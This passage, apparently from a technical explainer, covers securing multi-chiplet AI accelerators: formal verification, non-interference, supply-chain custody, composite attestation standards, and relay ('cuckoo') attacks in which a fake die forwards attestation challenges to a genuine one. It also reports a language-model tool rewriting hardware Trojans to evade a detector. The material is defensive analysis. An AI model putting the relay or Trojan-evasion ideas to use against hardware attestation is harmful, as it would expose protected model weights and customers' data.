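| Use | Cloud customer | A fresh attestation | Permission to release the model's decryption key |
| Repair or resale | Repairer and next owner | Old secrets are gone and new parts are genuine | An updated list and a new owner's key |

A mistake at one stage can undermine all the later ones. If the integrator records a counterfeit's identity as genuine, the counterfeit will pass every later check.

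### Simulation and formal proof

In simulation, engineers run a software model of the circuit on chosen inputs and look for wrong outputs. This works well for expected cases but covers only the inputs they try.

The address check in the NYU monitor handles eight possible requesters, two kinds of request and 32-bit addresses, which makes 2^36 different requests, or about 69 billion. A computer testing a million a second could try them all against one policy in 19 hours. But the circuit has to work for every policy, and the base address and mask add another 64 bits. Testing every combination would take about 40 million billion years.

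A formal proof covers all of these cases without trying them one by one. The engineer states a property, such as "the monitor passes only requests that a policy allows", and software translates the circuit and the property into logic. The software then either proves that no counterexample exists or produces one. Large circuits are difficult to verify this way because a circuit with n bits of storage can have up to 2^n states, so engineers usually prove properties of small blocks, not whole accelerators.

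A proof applies to the model that engineers gave the proof software, and the product may differ from that model. *PA-Boot* (2022) presents a protocol for processors to authenticate each other during secure boot, with a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. For speed, the researchers wrote a separate version in C and reviewed it against the formal model, so the theorem covers the C code only if that review missed nothing. The researchers expect the protocol to work for components inside one chip too, but left this to future work.

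### Tracking where a secret goes

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to each bit that depends on a secret and follows the label through the circuit. Suppose an access filter combines a secret bit with a permission bit using an AND gate. If the permission bit is 0, the output is 0 regardless of the secret and needs no label, but if it is 1, the output equals the secret and gets the label. A tracking tool raises an alarm if a labelled bit reaches a wire that an unauthorised chiplet can read.

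This would catch a Trojan that gets past the NYU monitor's data check by inverting a key, because the inverted bits keep their labels. But properly encrypted data also depends on the key, so the designer has to exempt the encryption engine's output, and a wrong exemption would hide a real leak.

Simulation with labels covers only the runs that the engineers try. To cover every run, they need a property they can prove.

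### Non-interference

The property is called non-interference. In plain words, if two runs differ only in a secret, an unauthorised chiplet must see the same outputs in both. As a formula:

O(s₁, x) = O(s₂, x) for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and all other inputs x

O is everything the unauthorised chiplet can observe, clock cycle by clock cycle, and x includes anything that chiplet sends.

For example, chiplets A and B share a memory controller. A reads memory if its secret bit is 1 and does nothing if the bit is 0. Meanwhile, B reads a value from its own memory:

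| | A's secret bit is 0 | A's secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value B receives | 5 | 5 |
| Cycle in which it arrives | 10 | 14 |

B reads only what it is allowed to read and gets the right value, so an address policy detects no violation. But the design fails this test because the arrival time reveals the secret. It would pass if B's answer always arrived in cycle 14, but it would be somewhat slower.

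The property relates two runs of the circuit, so a single run can't show whether it holds. Engineers can give the proof software two copies of the circuit, with the same ordinary inputs but different secrets, and use it to search for any difference in B's outputs. This doubles the number of storage bits, which makes the size problem worse.

The integrator can prove useful properties of its own interposer without the suppliers' designs, which it usually doesn't have. The verification software can treat an untrusted chiplet as able to send any message at any time, so the proof doesn't depend on what is inside that chiplet. Such a proof would be stronger evidence for the NYU monitors than the handful of simulated attacks described earlier.

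Strict non-interference is too strong a requirement for a whole accelerator. A model's answers depend on its weights, so a die that returns answers to users must receive data that depends on the weights. Designers have to specify which information flows are acceptable and prove that there are no others. The usual circuit models also leave out voltage and heat, so a proof based on them wouldn't rule out the physical side channels between dies. The proof also wouldn't reveal a Trojan that the foundry added later.

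### What accelerator makers and researchers check today

*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a 2025 survey by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, divides verification methods into those used before manufacture and those used after. Before manufacture, engineers can analyse the code, prove properties of the design or use fuzzing, which feeds the design large numbers of unusual inputs. Flaws are cheap to fix at this stage, but the tools work poorly on large designs and generally can't handle several attacks at once. After manufacture, tests run at full speed and can measure power draw or the effects of injected faults, but engineers see little of what happens inside the chip. Manufacturers then rely on penetration testers, whose results depend heavily on individual skill.

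In their survey, Islam and colleagues describe hardware security as a cat-and-mouse game in which each fix addresses one known attack. The SoFI tool, for example, checks a design against specified ways of injecting faults, so it may miss a new one. They also found that researchers have studied GPUs much more than Google's TPUs or the chips of Groq and SambaNova, and that there is no standard platform for comparing the security of different accelerators. The survey is brief and doesn't discuss chiplets or information-flow tracking, so the situation for multi-die accelerators is probably worse than it suggests.

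Language models could take over some of this work. In their August 2026 review, Knechtel and colleagues describe tools that write formal properties, locate bugs and look for Trojans in circuit code. One Trojan detector scored 99% on a measure that combines missed Trojans and false alarms. But another language-model tool rewrote Trojans until 83% of them got past a different type of detector, so a detector that scores well on known Trojans may miss rewritten ones.

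The same review found that nobody had applied language models to securing chiplet systems. Knechtel and colleagues attribute this to a lack of understanding of how the interconnect works, which suppliers to trust and how the active interposer is configured. But they didn't test a current model on such a design, so their finding is stronger evidence of missing tools than of a limit on what the models can do. The AI agents that found dozens of bugs in Caliptra worked on a single root of trust. A chiplet tool would need information about the whole package, including which company made each die and what each die may access. Much of that information is confidential, which may be a bigger obstacle than the models' ability.

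### From the factory to the first boot

The assembly company tests whether the dies work and whether the bonds between them conduct. A scheme like *SAFE-SiP* can also check the chiplets' identities at this stage. The integrator should then receive a list showing which die is in which position.

Samuel (2026), in *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, lists attacks at this stage that are easier than altering the silicon, such as stealing provisioning keys, replacing firmware or changing settings in write-once memory. Samuel, who writes for Cadence, recommends that every chiplet leave its factory locked, so that only its authorised owner can install anything. Each company in the chain would then sign control over to the next.

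Locking a chiplet conflicts with testing it, because the assembly company needs some access to find a bad bond. A reasonable compromise is to let the company test the connections but not read memory or load firmware.

At first boot, the integrator checks each die against the supplier's records, installs approved firmware and closes the debug ports. A presentation from SNIA (2022), a storage industry association, sets out rules for this stage. Provisioning must give each device an identity that nobody can copy or change. Measurements should cover the debug state and other settings as well as firmware. The device must be recoverable after a failed secure boot, so the recovery path needs the same signature checks as a normal start.

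The signatures identify who approved each hand-off, but they don't prove that the chiplet is intact, because a foundry that had inserted a Trojan would also sign. Samuel's further claim that attestation can demonstrate that every manufacturing stage preserved the chiplet's integrity is therefore too strong.

### Attesting a package with four chiplets

Suppose a package has a base die, two compute dies and an I/O die, and a cloud customer wants to check all four before uploading a model. The customer has a policy that lists the expected die and the approved firmware measurement for each position. It also specifies the topology, in which the base die connects directly to the other three. Real identities and measurements are much longer than these:

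| Position | Expected die | Approved measurement | Signed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | B-104 | 3F | 7192, 3F |
| Compute 0 | K-221 | 8A | 7192, 8A |
| Compute 1 | K-222 | 8A | 7192, 8A |
| I/O | P-078 | C1 | 7192, C1 |

1. The customer picks a fresh random number, 7192, and sends it to the base die.
2. The base die passes the number to the other three dies over SPDM. Each signs the number together with its own measurement.
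3. The base die hashes each signed reply and lists the hashes by position. It adds the random number and its own measurement, and signs the whole list.
4. The customer receives this combined report along with the three original replies. The customer checks all four signatures and random numbers, recomputes the hashes, and compares the dies, measurements and positions with the policy.

The combined report reveals several kinds of cheating. If an attacker leaves out the I/O die, the list of positions is incomplete. If the attacker reuses an old reply from compute die 0, the reply contains the wrong random number. If the attacker swaps the labels on the two compute dies, their identities no longer match their positions. A policy that accepted any genuine compute die in either position would not detect the swap.

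### Standards for combined reports

RFC 9334, the remote attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a composite device as one whose trustworthiness depends on an appraisal of all its parts. Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* that this definition does not specify whether each part signs its own evidence or who appraises that evidence.

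They therefore sort the possible arrangements into classes. In the simplest, a lead component reads the others' memory and reports on them, so the others need no keys. In the next, each component signs its own evidence and the lead component passes it on, as in the four-chiplet example. In another, the lead component judges the evidence itself and reports the results. A package whose small chiplets have only symmetric keys would need something like this arrangement. At the end of August 2026, Richardson and colleagues moved the taxonomy to their working group's wiki, so it is now a reference, not a future standard.

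The closest thing to a standard format for the combined report is a draft dated September 1, 2026, by Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, engineers at Microsoft and Nvidia. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* describes one signed report for a whole server. Customers currently have to collect a separate report from each device. EAT, the Entity Attestation Token, is an existing IETF format for attestation reports, but no IETF working group has adopted the draft. It is written for servers with parts such as GPUs and network cards, but the same structure would suit a package with the base die in the lead.

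The draft allows untrusted software to collect the replies. That software can drop or mislabel a reply but can't forge one, because the customer checks each device's own signature as well as the lead component's. The lead component signs only a 48-byte hash for each reply, so its work stays small even when the replies are long. For a package with twelve logic dies, the eleven hashes would total 528 bytes.

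One weakness is that the draft protects the combined report with only an elliptic-curve signature, without a post-quantum one like Caliptra's. Forging the combined report wouldn't let an attacker forge the devices' own replies, but the customer could no longer rely on the lead component's measurements or its list of positions.

Suppliers may also want to verify their own chiplets, since each knows which firmware it has approved. Another IETF draft covers this case by having a lead verifier receive the combined evidence.

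### Four valid signatures from two places

Suppose the assembly company keeps compute die K-222 and seals a fake in its place. The genuine die runs approved firmware on a test board in the attacker's laboratory.

When the base die sends 7192 to the compute 1 position, the fake die forwards it to the laboratory, perhaps through the I/O die and the server's network connection. The genuine K-222 signs 7192 and 8A, and the fake die passes the reply back. Every entry in the table stays the same, and all four signatures are valid. The customer then uploads the model, and the fake die can read any weights that reach it unencrypted.

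K-222's signature proves that whoever holds its private key received 7192 and reported 8A, but not where K-222 is. The base die can correctly report that a valid reply came in through the right port, but that would also be true of a relayed reply. The customer receives the same evidence in both cases, so checking it can't show whether the reply was relayed.

Security researchers call this a cuckoo attack. *simTPM* (2019) describes the same problem with the security chips in ordinary computers, where the verifier can tell that a chip is genuine but not that it is the intended one. Sun and colleagues state that their format doesn't prove physical location or prevent relays between components, and they leave both to additional hardware.

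An attacker may not need a fake die. If malware controls the real compute die and can intercept the challenge before it reaches that die's root of trust, it can forward the challenge to a clean die elsewhere and return the clean measurement. This works only if the policy accepts any genuine die of the right model, since the clean die has a different identity. Checking against a list of exact identities stops this attack, but it doesn't stop an assembly company that has kept the original die and can forward challenges to it.

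### Ways to detect a relay

Timing is the most obvious defence. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes proposals to measure how long the trusted device takes to answer. A signal in a cable takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre, so a die 10 metres away adds at least 100 nanoseconds to a round trip. The base die has to make the measurement, because delays between the customer and the data centre vary by far more than that. The exchange must also be very simple, because computing a signature takes much longer than the added delay. A genuine die hidden 20 centimetres away on the same board would add only 2 nanoseconds, which is much harder to detect.

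**A direct connection** to each root of trust stops the malware version. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) warns that any interface that doesn't lead straight to the root of trust passes through something an attacker might control. As one remedy, it considers having the root of trust answer only challenges that arrive on a particular verified wire. In a UCIe package, the star-shaped management network could provide such wires. But these wires wouldn't help against a fake die, because the attacker can connect the genuine die to the wiring it requires.

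**A secret tied to the location** could also expose a relay. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses one to detect relays between computers with trusted execution environments. One protected program encrypts the verifier's random number with a key that only programs on the same machine can derive, and a second tries to decrypt it. Decryption fails if the request has gone to another machine. A secret stored in each chiplet wouldn't be tied to the location, because it would go to the laboratory with K-222. InterPUF is also vulnerable to relays. Its secret comes from the interposer and stays in the package, but a fake chiplet could forward the garbled circuit to the genuine one and return the answer.

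The wire-delay measurements by Deric and Holcomb look more promising because they test the connection to the die actually installed. But the integrator would need a reference measurement from a package it knew to be genuine, because if the assembly company installed a fake die before the first measurement, the reference would describe the fake.

**Encrypting the link** limits the damage most. If the base die agrees on session keys with K-222 during attestation and encrypts everything it sends to compute 1, the fake receives only ciphertext. It could forward that to the laboratory, but a full-speed UCIe link carries far more data than a hidden connection could. The fake could pass the attestation but couldn't read the weights or do the computation. An attacker could still probe the genuine die in the laboratory, at whatever speed the hidden connection allowed.

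A relay attack seems fairly unlikely inside one company's sealed package, since the attacker would have to build a convincing fake and get it through assembly. The attack is more realistic between packages in a server, where someone can swap a card or reroute a cable. The switches that Nvidia's Blackwell customers can't attest are part of the same problem. In both cases, the keys that protect the data should come from the same exchange that proves the device's identity.

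### Repair and resale

A technician can't normally replace one die in a sealed package, so a repair usually means a new package or board. Someone then has to update the server's list of expected identities, or a proper repair will look like an attack. If the technician can update the list alone, they could pass off a malicious part as a legitimate replacement. The owner should therefore approve each change with a separate signature.

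Before resale, the owner erases its keys and data and signs a message containing the new owner's public key. The package checks the signature, records the new key and increments a counter so nobody can replay an old transfer. The new owner then installs its own secrets and requests a fresh attestation.

The hardest case is an owner that goes bankrupt or loses its key, because nobody could then take over the hardware without an override. The manufacturer could hold one, but anyone who stole it, or persuaded the manufacturer to use it, could take control of packages that still have an owner. Requiring the override to erase every customer secret first would protect the data, but not the owner's control of the machine.
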